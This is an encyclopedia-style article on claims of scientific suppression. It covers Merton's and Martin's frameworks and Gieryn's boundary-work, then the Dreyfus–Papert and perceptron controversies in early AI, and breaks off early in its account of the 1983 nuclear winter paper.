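# Claims that unwelcome conclusions about AI and existential risk are suppressed in research

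## What counts as suppressing a scientific conclusion

Researchers who reach an unpopular conclusion about a dangerous technology sometimes say that a university, journal, funder or employer rejected their work because of that conclusion. People have made this complaint about early criticism of artificial intelligence (AI) and about research on the climatic effects of nuclear war, the safety of particle colliders, and existential risk (the risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's prospects). The institution usually answers that the work was weak or that the researcher broke a rule. Some of the rejected warnings were wrong, some were right, and others remain unresolved.

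Suppression means penalising or blocking a person or a finding because the conclusion is unwelcome, rather than because the work is poor. Outsiders have trouble telling the difference, since a journal sends much the same letter whether it is declining a bad paper or a sound but embarrassing one. The conclusions at issue are nearly always contrarian, meaning that most specialists or the responsible institution reject them at the time. A contrarian conclusion may be a warning or a denial that a popular warning has any substance.

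### How a claim gains acceptance

Scientists assess a new claim in several stages before they accept it as knowledge. The author sends a paper to a journal, where an editor either rejects it or sends it for peer review, in which other specialists assess it before the journal accepts it. After publication, other groups may try to replicate the result by getting it again with fresh data or in another laboratory. Grant panels and hiring committees make similar judgements about people and their proposed work. Editors and committees often turn work down, usually because it has faults or because someone else's is better.

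In *The Normative Structure of Science*, the sociologist Robert Merton (1942) described four moral rules behind these checks. No one had codified them, so he inferred them from what scientists do, what they write about the scientific spirit, and what makes them indignant. Universalism requires scientists to judge a claim by impersonal criteria fixed in advance, whoever makes it, and to open careers to anyone competent. "Communism", his term for the common ownership of findings, obliges scientists to publish them. Disinterestedness describes a system in which scrutiny by fellow experts deters cheating, so it does not depend on scientists having pure motives. Organised scepticism requires scientists to suspend judgement on a belief and examine it by empirical and logical standards, even when a church or a government would prefer they didn't.

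Under organised scepticism, a scientist with a surprising result should expect doubt, and colleagues who look for flaws in the method are doing their job. Merton's impersonal criteria also make contrarian conclusions harder to establish, since one of them is agreement with previously confirmed knowledge. A paper that contradicts a large body of earlier results needs stronger evidence than one that agrees with them, and a referee who asks for that evidence is not suppressing the paper's conclusion.

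Scientists may not actually behave this way. Brian Martin, a former applied mathematician who became a social scientist, has collected cases of mistreated dissenters since the late 1970s. His *Strategies for Dissenting Scientists* (1998) suggests that "counternorms" such as emotional commitment and organised dogmatism, an idea he takes from Ian Mitroff, may describe science just as well as Merton's norms do. Merton had already partly answered this objection. During the First World War, scientists on both sides accused enemy colleagues of nationalist bias and incompetence, and Merton observed that such bias is a disgrace only to people who accept universalism as the standard. His norms work better as a standard for judging conduct than as a description of it, and anyone who complains of suppression is appealing to that standard.

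### Martin's account of suppression

In *Suppression of Dissent in Science* (1999), Martin defines suppression as what happens when a powerful interest group, such as a corporation, a government department or a profession, sees a scientist's research, teaching or public statement as a threat, and the group's agents or supporters try to stop the activity or to undermine or punish the scientist. He uses "repression" only for physical violence.

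Colleagues tend to ignore a dissenter at first. If the dissenter submits a paper, an editor may reject it without sending it to referees. Attacks tend to come when these responses fail, typically because the dissenter has found publicity or an outside following. The methods Martin lists include ostracism, petty harassment, rumours about character, blocked publications and appointments, withdrawn grants, demotion, dismissal and blacklisting.

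Employers use many of the same measures on people who are bad at their jobs, so Martin proposes a "double standard test", which compares the institution's treatment of the dissenter with its treatment of other scientists with similar records. If a laboratory demotes a scientist who has spoken out about a carcinogen but leaves alone colleagues whose records are no better, the official explanation looks unconvincing. The test works best for rare events such as dismissals, where publication lists and past appraisals are often available to compare. It works badly for rejected papers, failed job applications and refused grants, because these are common and the records are usually closed.

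Martin (2014), in *Dissent in science*, adds timing (trouble that starts soon after the scientist speaks out) and pattern (a run of similar cases in one field) as signs of suppression. He also considers where a critic sends the complaint. Disputing a finding by writing to the author's boss, instead of to the author or a journal, puts pressure on the author's career.

*Critics of pesticides* (Martin, 1996) describes the case of Melvin Reuber, a pathologist at the Frederick Cancer Research Center in Maryland, whose re-readings of animal tissue slides had helped the case for banning several pesticides. In 1980 the Center's director, Michael Hanna, rated him outstanding and raised his salary. In January 1981 a toxicologist at California's agriculture department complained to the National Cancer Institute, the Center's parent body, that Reuber's work was damaging the state's pesticide programme.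 By late March Hanna had written Reuber a severe reprimand. He accused Reuber of using Center letterhead for private research on the pesticide malathion and doubted that he had examined every slide, of which there were up to 24,000. Hanna calculated that the job would have taken 333 days at five minutes a slide, but the repository's records showed far less time. An industry newsletter printed almost the whole letter in April, and Reuber resigned nine days later. He sued the newsletter for libel and won $875,000, but lost on final appeal.

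The timing and the complaint to the employer suggest suppression. Yet Hanna's charges concerned conduct, and they had some substance. Reuber admitted that he had skipped the Center's internal review because he expected it to be hostile. In his defence, he and other pathologists said that most slides take far less than five minutes. To test for a double standard, we would need to know whether Hanna reprimanded other staff who published without that review, and Martin's account does not include this comparison.

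Martin answers doubts about any single case by collecting many, chiefly from disputes over pesticides, nuclear power and the fluoridation of drinking water. But he says himself that publicised cases overrepresent dismissals and prominent people. Some of the testimony also comes from people with a grievance. Much of what he reports about George Waldbott, the leading scientific opponent of fluoridation in the United States, rests on Waldbott's own writings. In 1996 Martin acknowledged that no one had done a controlled study of whether cases like Reuber's were typical. He also warns that one side in a controversy is not correct just because it is suppressed.

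### Boundary work

Specialists can also keep a conclusion out by arguing that it is not science. The sociologist Thomas Gieryn called this "boundary-work" in *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science* (1983). He studied how scientists distinguish science from non-science in practice, whereas philosophers had long searched for the feature that separates science from everything else. He found that scientists credit science with whatever characteristics best set it apart from their current rival. They do this to extend their authority into another profession's territory, to protect their autonomy by blaming outsiders for harmful uses of research, and to keep posts and prestige from competitors, whom they label "pseudo" or "amateur". The last purpose matters most for claims of suppression.

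His example comes from early nineteenth-century Edinburgh, where phrenologists claimed to read a person's character from bumps on the skull. Their most vocal local champion, George Combe, wanted recognition as a scientist. The philosopher William Hamilton tested Combe's claim that the cerebellum controlled sexual activity and was larger in men than in women, and found the opposite. Combe replied that phrenology was an "estimative" science, not an exact one. Anatomists objected that phrenologists put religious and political ambitions first and bypassed experts by appealing to popular opinion. Combe answered that the experts had already made up their minds, and compared himself to Galileo, Harvey and Newton. Edinburgh University denied him its chair of Logic, and the British Association for the Advancement of Science would not let him form a phrenological section.

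Phrenology was wrong, and Hamilton's measurements were a good reason to reject it. But Gieryn also shows that the anatomists had reputations and a settled division of university labour to defend, and that physiological psychologists later took over some phrenological ideas without accepting Combe as a scientist. He accuses no one of bad faith. Good reasons and professional interests both favoured rejecting phrenology, as they often do in such cases. Specialists use the same language to exclude outsiders whether they are right or wrong, and either kind of outsider can claim to be like Galileo, which makes later disputes awkward to judge.

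### Five kinds of treatment

Complaints of suppression often conflate five kinds of treatment: rejection on the merits, neglect, self-censorship, penalties for the conclusion, and penalties for conduct.

Rejection on the merits means turning work down for faults that would count equally against work with a welcome conclusion. Martin (2001), in *Science*, an encyclopedia entry on censorship, doubts that this category is clear-cut, because reviewers' ideas of a valid question and a valid method come from the dominant way of thinking in their field. He even says that science in its present form could not exist without censorship in this general sense, which stretches the word to cover ordinary refereeing. Clark, Jussim, Frey and colleagues (2023), in *Prosocial motives underlie scientific censorship by scientists*, define censorship more narrowly, as action to keep particular ideas from an audience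 "for reasons other than low scientific quality". A weaker version of Martin's point still holds, because referees can apply their field's standards honestly and be mistaken. Specialists once treated continental drift as outlandish, for example, and later accepted it.

A conclusion can be neglected without anyone being hostile to it. Scientists are busy with experiments and grant applications, and most breakthroughs announced by outsiders come to nothing, so it is sensible to ignore them. Funders can leave a subject short of money simply by funding related subjects generously. Martin thinks that uneven funding marginalises some views more effectively than attacks on individuals do. A researcher who gets no reply and no grant may well be unable to tell whether the cause is neglect or hostility.

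Researchers self-censor when they withhold or soften a conclusion for fear of the consequences. This produces no rejection letter, and they may not notice they are doing it. Martin cites a 1995 survey by Wilson and Barnes of 70 senior Australian environmental scientists, more than half of whom believed that speaking out on environmental issues could endanger a scientist's career or funding. The survey measured this fear, which may or may not be well founded, but did not count how many conclusions were withheld.

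Penalizing researchers for their conclusions is suppression in the plain sense, and so is blocking the findings themselves. Martin reports that the Dutch Chief Inspector of Health pressed a health board to prevent publication of Mien Bulthuis's dissertation on fluoride and an enzyme because it might add to public concern. If the report is accurate, the inspector objected to the finding's effect, regardless of its quality.

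A penalty for conduct punishes something the researcher did, such as breaching a publication rule or mistreating a colleague, and it can be fair even when the conclusion is also unwelcome. It begins to become suppression when an institution enforces the rule only against people with unwelcome conclusions, or when the offence is mainly telling the public. Hanna's reprimand has elements of both. He objected that Reuber had used "an unreviewed forum" and excited the public, but it is hard to imagine him writing the same letter if Reuber had found malathion harmless.

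### Why motive is hard to prove

Telling these apart mostly means establishing why somebody acted, and Martin concedes that no one can prove suppression conclusively in a particular case. Someone may apply pressure by telephone and leave no record, or a manager may act unprompted to stay on good terms with a funder. In 1976, for example, Martin's first full-time employer, a centre for environmental studies in Canberra, did not renew his contract. He thinks this was because he was too outspoken, but he never had enough evidence to show it.

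People can suppress research while sincerely believing they are doing the right thing, so a lack of bad faith doesn't rule out suppression. In House and Martin's *Dissent in Science and Medicine* (2025), Martin says he has yet to meet anyone who penalizes dissenters and sees this as suppressing dissent. They believe they are defending good work against malcontents and poor performers. Clark and colleagues argue that scientists do much of the censoring themselves, often to protect vulnerable groups or curb misinformation. They allow that the benefits may sometimes outweigh the harms, but say nobody has yet studied either empirically.

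Both parties also have reasons to prefer their own version. A researcher whose paper failed would rather think it was too bold than too careless, and claiming to have been silenced can win an audience the paper never had. Martin notes that attacks on dissenters sometimes backfire by giving them more visibility and support. An institution that admitted to punishing a conclusion would be admitting that it broke the norm its authority rests on, and it might be sued. It will cite performance or procedure instead, which may be the real reason.

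People who study suppression also have a stake in the issue. Clark and colleagues' paper had 39 authors, and 24 of them were members of Heterodox Academy, which campaigns for open inquiry and viewpoint diversity (Heterodox Academy, 2023). One of the 39, Musa al-Gharbi (2023), wrote that a critic of the paper had "modeled the very phenomenon" it highlighted, by justifying censorship for prosocial ends. But arguing that censorship is sometimes justified is not itself censorship. If every objection counts as evidence of suppression, no reply could count against the charge.

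Motives often can't be determined, so most of the usable evidence concerns what people did and how they treated comparable work. Five questions help identify this evidence.

1. What did the researcher conclude, and on what evidence? A weak argument gives an institution grounds for refusal that have nothing to do with the conclusion.
2. What did anyone do about it, and who did it? An unanswered letter and a dismissal call for different explanations, and an employer has powers that a hostile reviewer lacks.
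3. What reason did they give? A reason on record from the time is worth more than one supplied after a public row.
4. Did comparable work with a welcome conclusion get different treatment? This is Martin's test widened from people to papers and grants, and it is usually the hardest of the five to answer.
5. How has the conclusion fared since? Later vindication does not prove suppression, because honest referees make mistakes, and later refutation does not excuse it, because an institution can mistreat someone who is wrong.

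## Early disputes in AI research over Dreyfus's critique and the perceptron

In the 1960s, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) took part in two disputes that people still cite as cases of a field silencing its critics. Most AI researchers there wrote programs that manipulate symbols by explicit rules, an approach now called symbolic AI. Hubert Dreyfus, who taught philosophy at MIT, concluded that this approach was near its limit, a conclusion that threatened AI as a whole. Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at Cornell, thought machines should instead learn from examples, using networks of simplified neurons, and his approach competed with symbolic AI for funding.

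### Dreyfus's argument

The RAND Corporation, a research institute in California, hired Dreyfus as a consultant in 1964. The paper he wrote there, *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (Dreyfus, 1965), starts from a pattern he saw in the field. Programs did well at simple tasks and then ran into more trouble than researchers had expected. The researchers assumed that intelligent activities differ only in complexity, so they took each early success as a step towards the harder tasks.

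Dreyfus thought people process information in three ways that a digital program leaves out. They stay aware of background facts without listing them, which he called "fringe consciousness". They tolerate ambiguity, making a term only as precise as the situation requires. They distinguish essential features from accidental ones. He illustrated the first with a bet on a horse race. The jockey may have quarrelled with the owner, or the horse may be allergic to goldenrod, and no list of these factors is complete. A program would never finish checking them all, and if it left some out, it would sometimes do worse than an intelligent human.

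Dreyfus sorted intelligent activity into four areas and held that digital computers could manage only two of them. He placed checkers in one of these two because he thought a machine could calculate far enough ahead, but he placed chess and go outside them. Significant progress in the other two areas would have to wait for "computers of an entirely different sort", of which the brain was the only known example. Dreyfus therefore left open the possibility of an intelligent machine, but denied that anyone could create one by programming a digital computer. His title compares AI researchers to an alchemist who has made quicksilver and many beautifully coloured solutions, but no gold.

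RAND hesitated for months before issuing Dreyfus's paper in December 1965, according to Pamela McCorduck's history of the field, *Machines Who Think* (1979). It had reason to hesitate both because Dreyfus was a philosopher writing about programming and because his main targets, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, had done some of their pioneering work at RAND. Simon told McCorduck that he resented seeing RAND's name on the paper. But RAND did publish it, so it can be accused at most of delaying the paper.

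### Papert's reply

Seymour Papert, a South African mathematician who had come to MIT in 1963, answered Dreyfus in a memo titled *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus: A Budget of Fallacies* (Papert, 1968). Papert says he does not dispute Dreyfus's conclusions, which he says his maiden Aunt Agatha holds just as firmly, but he objects to the arguments. Several of his objections are good.

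Human bettors do not consider every factor in a horse race either, and one who has never heard about the goldenrod will lose the same bet as the machine. Dreyfus had shown at most that a machine could not be infallible, but he used this to argue against the more modest aim of matching ordinary people. Papert called this error the "superhuman human fallacy".

Dreyfus also argued that a computer would get stuck on an ambiguous sentence, because the meaning of each word depends on the others and the machine would have to settle every word before it could settle any. Papert answered with a pair of equations, x + y = 101 and x − y = 99. Neither gives x or y by itself, but together they give x = 100 and y = 1. Programmers also routinely define functions in terms of themselves. For example, they define the factorial of n as n times the factorial of n − 1, and stop the regress by setting the factorial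 of 0 to 1. So mutual dependence does not make a problem unsolvable. Papert had not shown that the same methods would work for translation, and he admitted that ambiguity was a serious difficulty for programs that dealt with speech, vision or text.

Some of Dreyfus's mistakes were arithmetical. He had written that a checkers program could explore all possibilities as many as twenty moves deep, which a chess program could not. Papert assumed five legal moves per turn, a low estimate for checkers, which gives 5²⁰ or about 95 trillion sequences. At a few microseconds each, a computer would need years to choose one move and centuries to finish a game. Dreyfus's argument required a difference in kind between the two games, but they differ only in degree, with about 7 legal moves per position in checkers and about 30 in chess.

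Dreyfus also misread experiments. He noted that MIT's robot took minutes to pick up a block and doubted that such a machine could play ping-pong. Papert explained that the experimenters had chosen a slow electronic eye because it was easier to program, and that they cut the time tenfold while Dreyfus's article was in press.

The objection to Dreyfus's critique that has held up best is that it rested on little evidence. He drew conclusions about every possible digital computer from a few early programs, most of them in an anthology published in 1963. Programmers had written them with little effort by later standards, and Papert thought some were full of bugs. Dreyfus never asked what a computer with a thousand or a million times the capacity might do.

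Papert mixed these points with a good deal of abuse. He found technical nonsense on every page of the paper and compared Dreyfus's comments on programs to the moves of the worst chess program. He also wrote of an "amateur scientist syndrome" and objected to the *Review of Metaphysics* intruding into control engineering. Papert was doing boundary work in Gieryn's sense, because he was asking readers to discount Dreyfus for his profession as well as his errors. The errors were real, though, and Papert documented them at length.

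Papert also reported a chess game that Dreyfus had lost to a computer. Dreyfus had twice told the story of a ten-year-old who beat an early program by Newell, Simon and their colleague Cliff Shaw, and he had written that no chess program could play even amateur chess. In 1967 Papert arranged for him to play a new program by Richard Greenblatt of MIT, which beat him soundly. A computing newsletter, *SIGART*, printed the game with Dreyfus's sentence about amateur chess as its only comment. Dreyfus protested that he had been describing existing programs, not predicting. That is a fair reading of the sentence, but Papert made a good point in reply, that a description of the programs of 1965 could not support a claim that computers were near the limit of what they could do.

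Dreyfus later recalled that his MIT colleagues in AI did not dare to be seen having lunch with him. Joseph Weizenbaum, an MIT computer scientist who disagreed with much of Dreyfus's argument, remembered eating with him openly to protest their behavior. Daniel Crevier reports both recollections in his history *AI* (1993). The shunning was a penalty that a weak argument does not excuse, but nobody kept Dreyfus's conclusion out of print. He restated it in the *Review of Metaphysics* in 1967 and expanded it into a book, *What Computers Can't Do*, in 1972.

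Martin's test for double standards gives a mixed result here. In 1957 Simon and Newell had forecast that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. They were wrong by thirty years. Papert conceded that many people had said silly things about AI, yet he spent his long memo on a sceptic and defended Simon as a model of self-criticism. He would say that he was judging the quality of arguments, not forecasts. Still, the enthusiasts' forecasts rested on little more evidence than Dreyfus's doubts did.

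Later systems, all running on digital machines, overturned most of what Dreyfus said about digital computers. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, largely by the kind of calculation that Dreyfus thought hopeless for chess, and DeepMind's AlphaGo beat a leading go professional in 2016. *Neurons spike back* (Cardon, Cointet and Mazières, 2018) describes how neural networks brought the breakthrough in image recognition and automatic translation after 2010.

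Dreyfus was more accurate about the short term and about method. Symbolic programs struggled for decades with context and common sense, as he had said they would, and translation improved greatly once programmers stopped writing the rules by hand and let networks learn from examples. The vindication his admirers see in this is partial at best, because he had claimed that no digital computer could do such things, however anyone programmed it.

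### What a single-layer perceptron can and cannot compute

In his memo, Papert attacked a second group of extremists, the "romantic" researchers who expected intelligence to emerge from randomly connected or self-organising machines. He and Marvin Minsky, a leading figure in AI at MIT, were then working on a mathematical study of the best-known machine of this type, Rosenblatt's perceptron. The sociologist Mikel Olazaran later traced what happened to the perceptron in his Edinburgh thesis, *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (Olazaran, 1991). He interviewed Minsky, several early neural-network researchers and two former officials of the Office of Naval Research (ONR), which had funded Rosenblatt.

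Rosenblatt and ONR presented the perceptron to the press in Washington in July 1958. A simulation on an IBM computer had learned to tell whether a square lay on the left or right of its field of view, and was right 97 times out of 100. The *New York Times* reported that the Navy expected the machine to walk, talk, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence.

The version Rosenblatt's team built had 400 input units (the "retina"), 512 association units and 8 output units. Each association unit had fixed connections to at most 40 inputs. An output unit multiplies each signal it receives by a number called a weight, adds the results, and fires if the total exceeds a threshold. When the answer is wrong, a training rule adjusts the weights. Only the one set of connections leading to the output units can change, so researchers call the machine a single-layer perceptron. Rosenblatt showed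 that if any weights solve a task, the rule will find suitable ones after a finite number of corrections.

For some tasks no such weights exist. The simplest is "exclusive or" (XOR), which asks for output 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1, and output 0 otherwise. Suppose an output unit receives inputs x₁ and x₂ directly, with weights w₁ and w₂ and threshold θ, and fires when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ > θ. To compute XOR it must satisfy four inequalities:

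1. Inputs (0, 0) must give 0, so 0 ≤ θ.
2. Inputs (1, 0) must give 1, so w₁ > θ.
3. Inputs (0, 1) must give 1, so w₂ > θ.
4. Inputs (1, 1) must give 0, so w₁ + w₂ ≤ θ.

Adding the second and third conditions gives w₁ + w₂ > 2θ. The first condition requires θ ≥ 0, so 2θ ≥ θ and therefore w₁ + w₂ > θ, which contradicts the fourth. No choice of weights and threshold works, however long the training goes on.

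Adding one "hidden" unit between input and output removes the obstacle. Both inputs connect to the hidden unit with weights of 1, and its threshold is 1.5, so it fires only when both inputs are 1. Both inputs also connect directly to the output unit with weights of 1. The output unit has a threshold of 0.5 and receives the hidden unit's signal with a weight of −2. If one input is active, the output unit's total is 1 and it fires. If both are active, the total is 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 and it does not fire.

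Neural-network researchers knew about the limits of single-layer networks well before Minsky and Papert's book came out. J. K. Hawkins used XOR to illustrate them in a review published in 1961, and noted that networks with more layers could compute any logical function. But he reported that no one had found a general way to train the inner layers.

### What Minsky and Papert proved

Minsky and Papert's *Perceptrons* (1969) contains harder results than the XOR proof. They studied machines with association units, as in Rosenblatt's design, but limited how much of the retina could feed into each unit. Without some limit, a single unit could take input from the whole retina and do all the computation itself, which would make the network pointless. They called the largest number of inputs to any association unit the "order" of the perceptron.

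One of Minsky and Papert's tasks was parity, or deciding whether the number of active points is odd. XOR is parity with two points. They proved that a perceptron can compute parity only if at least one association unit takes input from every point on the retina. They also proved that the order required for connectedness, or deciding whether the active points form a single object, grows without limit as the retina grows. On a retina of 100 by 100 points, some units would each need input from many hundreds of points.

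They also gave a short proof for perceptrons whose association units each cover only a small circular patch. The proof uses four long figures that differ only at their two ends, which are too far apart for any unit to cover both. The first figure is disconnected. Changing either end alone makes it connected, but changing both leaves it disconnected. If the output unit's total is s for the first figure, and changing the left end adds a and changing the right end adds b, then changing both adds a + b, because no unit covers both ends. Classifying all four figures correctly therefore requires s ≤ θ, s + a > θ, s + b > θ and s + a + b ≤ θ. The first two conditions imply that a is positive, so s + a + b is greater than s + b, which is already above θ. The last condition therefore fails, much as the last inequality did for XOR.

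An ordinary serial program, however, can test connectedness easily and with very little memory. Minsky and Papert emphasised this comparison, which favoured the symbolic approach and the computers it used.

Minsky and Papert's theorems about single-layer machines still stand, but they proved nothing comparable about networks with several trainable layers. They gave an "intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile", called it an important problem to confirm or reject that judgement, and allowed that someone might yet discover a powerful learning theorem. This conjecture about multilayer networks turned out to be wrong.

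### How the controversy closed

Olazaran used two ideas from the sociologist Harry Collins to explain how this conjecture came to count as a finding. "Interpretative flexibility" means that scientists can in principle always read the same result in more than one way. "Closure" is the point at which a community treats a dispute as settled, whether or not every objection has been answered. Since the argument could go on indefinitely, Olazaran asks what stopped it in practice.

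Researchers disagreed about what the results in Minsky and Papert's book showed. David Block, a mathematician who had worked with Rosenblatt, replied in a 1970 review that humans are bad at parity and connectedness too. No one can see, for example, whether the number of dots in a newspaper photograph is odd or even. He argued that a machine with the same failings might be a better model of human perception. Block also complained that Minsky and Papert had treated an early stage of the work as the finished product, since Rosenblatt's group was already studying machines with more layers and with feedback. Bernard Widrow of Stanford, who ran another early neural-network project, told Olazaran that the book was good mathematics but largely irrelevant to the more complicated networks he had worked on.

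Block's reply about human vision has some force if the aim is to imitate people, but much less if it is to build a useful machine. Olazaran points out that Rosenblatt's supporters switched between these aims as it suited them.

Olazaran thinks the other side's advantage in money and standing decided the dispute. He cites James Fleck's figures, which show that the US Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) supplied about three quarters of American AI funding for ten years from 1964. ARPA concentrated this money on a few centres, chiefly MIT, Carnegie and Stanford, which also had the best computers. The neural-network group at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) did not get a computer for its simulations until 1964, late in its project. ONR, Rosenblatt's main backer, typically had $40,000 or $50,000 for a project, while ARPA could offer hundreds of thousands or even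 millions.

Symbolic researchers also edited the collections that newcomers read. Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman left neural networks out of *Computers and Thought* (1963), the most important early anthology and probably the source of most of Dreyfus's examples. They openly stated a "bias in favor of cognitive models", explaining at the time that progress on neural networks was barely discernible. Their stated reason concerned results, but they were also one party to the dispute judging its rival.

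Minsky and Papert wanted to affect funding. Minsky told Olazaran that neural-network researchers were seeking money for bigger machines but did not seem to be getting anywhere, and that this was when he and Papert tried to work out what such machines could do. In *One AI or Many?*, Papert (1988) admitted to "some hostility" behind *Perceptrons* and to a belief that others were wasting money and research effort. Trying to redirect money by publishing proofs is legitimate, even for people who want the money themselves, but it comes closer to suppression if funders then treat a conjecture as if it had been proved.

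The treatment of exaggeration looks more uneven. Rosenblatt's opponents called him a publicist and "a real medicine man", and later historians blame his claims for the reaction against him. Yet his 1962 book listed fifteen unsolved problems with perceptrons, including the ones that Minsky and Papert later analysed. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as saying that a machine with the general intelligence of an average person was three to eight years away. Minsky denied saying this, and Rosenblatt had also complained about his own press coverage. But Charles Rosen, whose SRI group had built the robot in the article, remembered that the article brought them a lot of notoriety, and Olazaran thinks it helped them with funding.

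A weakness in Olazaran's method is that he assumes one side's technical superiority is a result of the dispute being settled and so can't be what settled it. This rules out the simplest rival explanation, that researchers gave up on neural networks because they could not make them work. His own interviews contain a lot of evidence for that explanation.

### Did one book kill the field?

Two of the three main American groups working on neural networks had already left the field by 1969, when Minsky and Papert published *Perceptrons*. This conflicts with the popular story, in which Minsky and Papert showed that perceptrons could not compute XOR, funding collapsed, and neural networks lay dormant until the 1980s. Defenders of the claim that AI could cause human extinction sometimes cite that story as a precedent.

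Widrow's group tried for years to train networks with more than one adjustable layer and never found a general method. Widrow told Olazaran that, if anything, this was why he stopped. In the mid-1960s he moved to adaptive filters and antennas, where the learning rule he had invented with Marcian Hoff worked very well, and engineers later used it in modems. The SRI group gave up at about the same time. "I thought that we had reached pretty much as far as we could go," one of its leaders, Nils Nilsson, told Olazaran. The group's funding was also running out. Around 1966 it turned to symbolic AI and a mobile robot called Shakey.

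Only Rosenblatt was still working on perceptrons when the book appeared, and his money troubles had also started earlier. Marvin Denicoff, who was at ONR throughout the 1960s, said that Rosenblatt had failed to attract larger grants well before 1969. Denicoff said this was because Rosenblatt was doing traditional science and offered no large practical benefit, while military funders were starting to ask for one. Marshall Yovits, Denicoff's former ONR colleague, thought a large perceptron would have been pointless with the hardware of the day. Rosenblatt had also never received a security clearance because of his involvement in a peace movement during the Korean War, though ONR worked with him anyway. A Cornell colleague partly blamed his last financial difficulties on the Mansfield Amendment, which required military research to have direct military relevance. Rosenblatt died in a boating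 accident in 1971. Block's review remains his group's main answer to the book.

Minsky's arguments may still have done damage before he and Papert published them. He had debated Rosenblatt at conferences since the late 1950s, and in a 1961 paper he wrote that networks like Rosenblatt's could probably never recognise figures made of two separate parts. Early researchers confirmed to Olazaran that these criticisms had hurt the field by the mid-1960s. Minsky had also been a consultant to the SRI group, which hired his student Bertram Raphael to teach it symbolic programming. Rosen said that selling the robot project to ARPA took between a year and a half and two years, partly because some of those he had to persuade disliked perceptrons and knew his group's background. This suggests prejudice among funders, but ARPA eventually funded the project, and the researchers who changed direction said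 they did so because their networks had stopped improving.

Their most serious problem was the lack of a training method. When a multilayer network gives a wrong answer, the output alone does not show which inner weights caused the error. Backpropagation, the method that revived the field in the 1980s, works backwards from the error to calculate how much each weight contributed to it. This calculation requires units whose output varies smoothly with their input. Early researchers mostly used units that switched abruptly on or off, so a small change in a weight usually had no effect, and the method could not calculate that weight's contribution.

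Slow computers were also an obstacle, but more to practical use than to a demonstration. According to Papert, a network that learned XOR in the 1980s needed 2,232 repetitions of its training cycle. That is a small calculation for a network of a few units, and the IBM machine that simulated the perceptron in 1958 could have run something similar. Researchers therefore needed a better idea more than a better computer to give a convincing multilayer demonstration in the 1960s, but they needed both to build networks large enough to compete at translation or image recognition.

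Suppression is therefore a poor description of why most people left. Funders and editors did favour the symbolic side, and they may have discouraged the few who might have persisted. No one can know whether more money would have led someone to a usable training method sooner, and Denicoff warned against assuming it would have.

### How the history was rewritten

For years, the accepted account was that Minsky and Papert had shown that further progress with neural networks was impossible, and that researchers were therefore right to abandon them. In a later article, *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy* (1996), Olazaran argues that this account gained its authority from the rise of symbolic AI, whose proponents needed to justify their share of the resources. When neural networks returned in the late 1980s, researchers reopened the question and rewrote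 the history.

Papert retold the new version as a fairy tale. Symbolic AI is a jealous sister who wants to keep "Lord DARPA" (DARPA was ARPA's later name) and his money for herself, so she sends Minsky and Papert to kill Snow White, who stands for neural network research. They bring back a pig's heart as proof, since the book had dealt only with single-layer machines, and a few faithful researchers care for Snow White, who survives. In his defence, Papert says that more than half the book reports surprising things perceptrons can do. He blames its reception on a habit in AI of asking whether a kind of machine is good or bad in general, when he and Minsky had asked which tasks it was good for.

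Papert's defence is fair as far as the theorems go, but it is less convincing about the guess that multilayer networks were a dead end, which was exactly the kind of general judgment he disapproved of. In 1988 he still thought that the new networks' abilities were seriously exaggerated and that attempts to use them in practical applications were misleading. Networks of the same family have since become dominant in image recognition and machine translation, so that opinion has held up much less well than his mathematics.

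## How the nuclear winter finding was received

In 1983 five American scientists, three of whom worked for the US government, calculated that smoke from burning cities after a nuclear war could darken and freeze much of the Northern Hemisphere for months. They called this nuclear winter. If they were right, a country that destroyed its enemy's missiles in a surprise attack might still starve. The finding bore on American defence policy. President Ronald Reagan's administration was then enlarging the country's nuclear arsenal, and some of its officials thought the United States could win a nuclear war, or at least survive one.

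### From burning cities to failed harvests

The flash of a nuclear explosion over a city can ignite material kilometres away, and the blast starts more fires by rupturing gas lines. With enough fuel and little wind, these fires can merge into a firestorm, a mass fire whose rising central column pulls in air from every side. In their literature review *Whatever Happened to Nuclear Winter?*, Scouras, Ice and Proper (2024) explain that a firestorm consumes all the burnable fuel inside it and strongly affects how much smoke reaches the stratosphere.

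The smoke contains soot, or black carbon, which absorbs sunlight and warms the air around it. The warm air rises and carries the soot higher. Rain washes smoke out of the lower atmosphere within days or weeks. The stratosphere, which begins roughly 10 to 15 kilometres up, has almost no rain and little vertical mixing, so soot that gets there can spread round the globe and stay for years.

A soot layer with optical depth τ lets through a fraction e^(−τ) of a vertical beam of sunlight. τ is the mass of soot above each square metre multiplied by the area that one gram blocks, which is roughly 7.5 square metres for black carbon. Five million tonnes of soot spread evenly over the Earth comes to about 0.01 grams per square metre, so τ is about 0.07 and the layer blocks about 7 per cent of the beam. With 150 million tonnes, τ is about 2.2 and the layer blocks about 89 per cent. With 200,000 tonnes,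 it blocks about 0.3 per cent. These calculations ignore scattered and slanting light, but they show why the amount of soot that reaches the stratosphere matters so much.

The soot cools land faster than it cools the oceans. Less water evaporates from cooler seas, so less rain falls. Growing seasons shorten, and a single summer frost can kill a crop even where average cooling is modest. Countries far from the war would therefore lose harvests too, at a time when they could not count on imports.

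### The 1983 paper

Paul Crutzen and John Birks had estimated in 1982 how much sunlight the smoke from burning forests would block, but they did not work out the effect on temperature. Few people had studied the fires a nuclear war would start. In *Whole World on Fire* (2003), Lynn Eden argued that American war planners had for decades counted blast damage and left out fire damage, largely because they had routines for calculating only blast damage. This neglect began long before the theory of nuclear winter existed, so it did not start as a reaction to the theory.

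Richard Turco, Brian Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and Carl Sagan added burning cities to the calculation and published *Nuclear winter* (1983) in the journal *Science*. People soon called both the group and the paper TTAPS, after the authors' initials. They used a model built for volcanic dust, and Sagan (1983) wrote that it had reproduced the cooling after major eruptions, generally a fraction of a degree. That check was useful but weak, because the paper forecast cooling many times greater, caused mostly by smoke.

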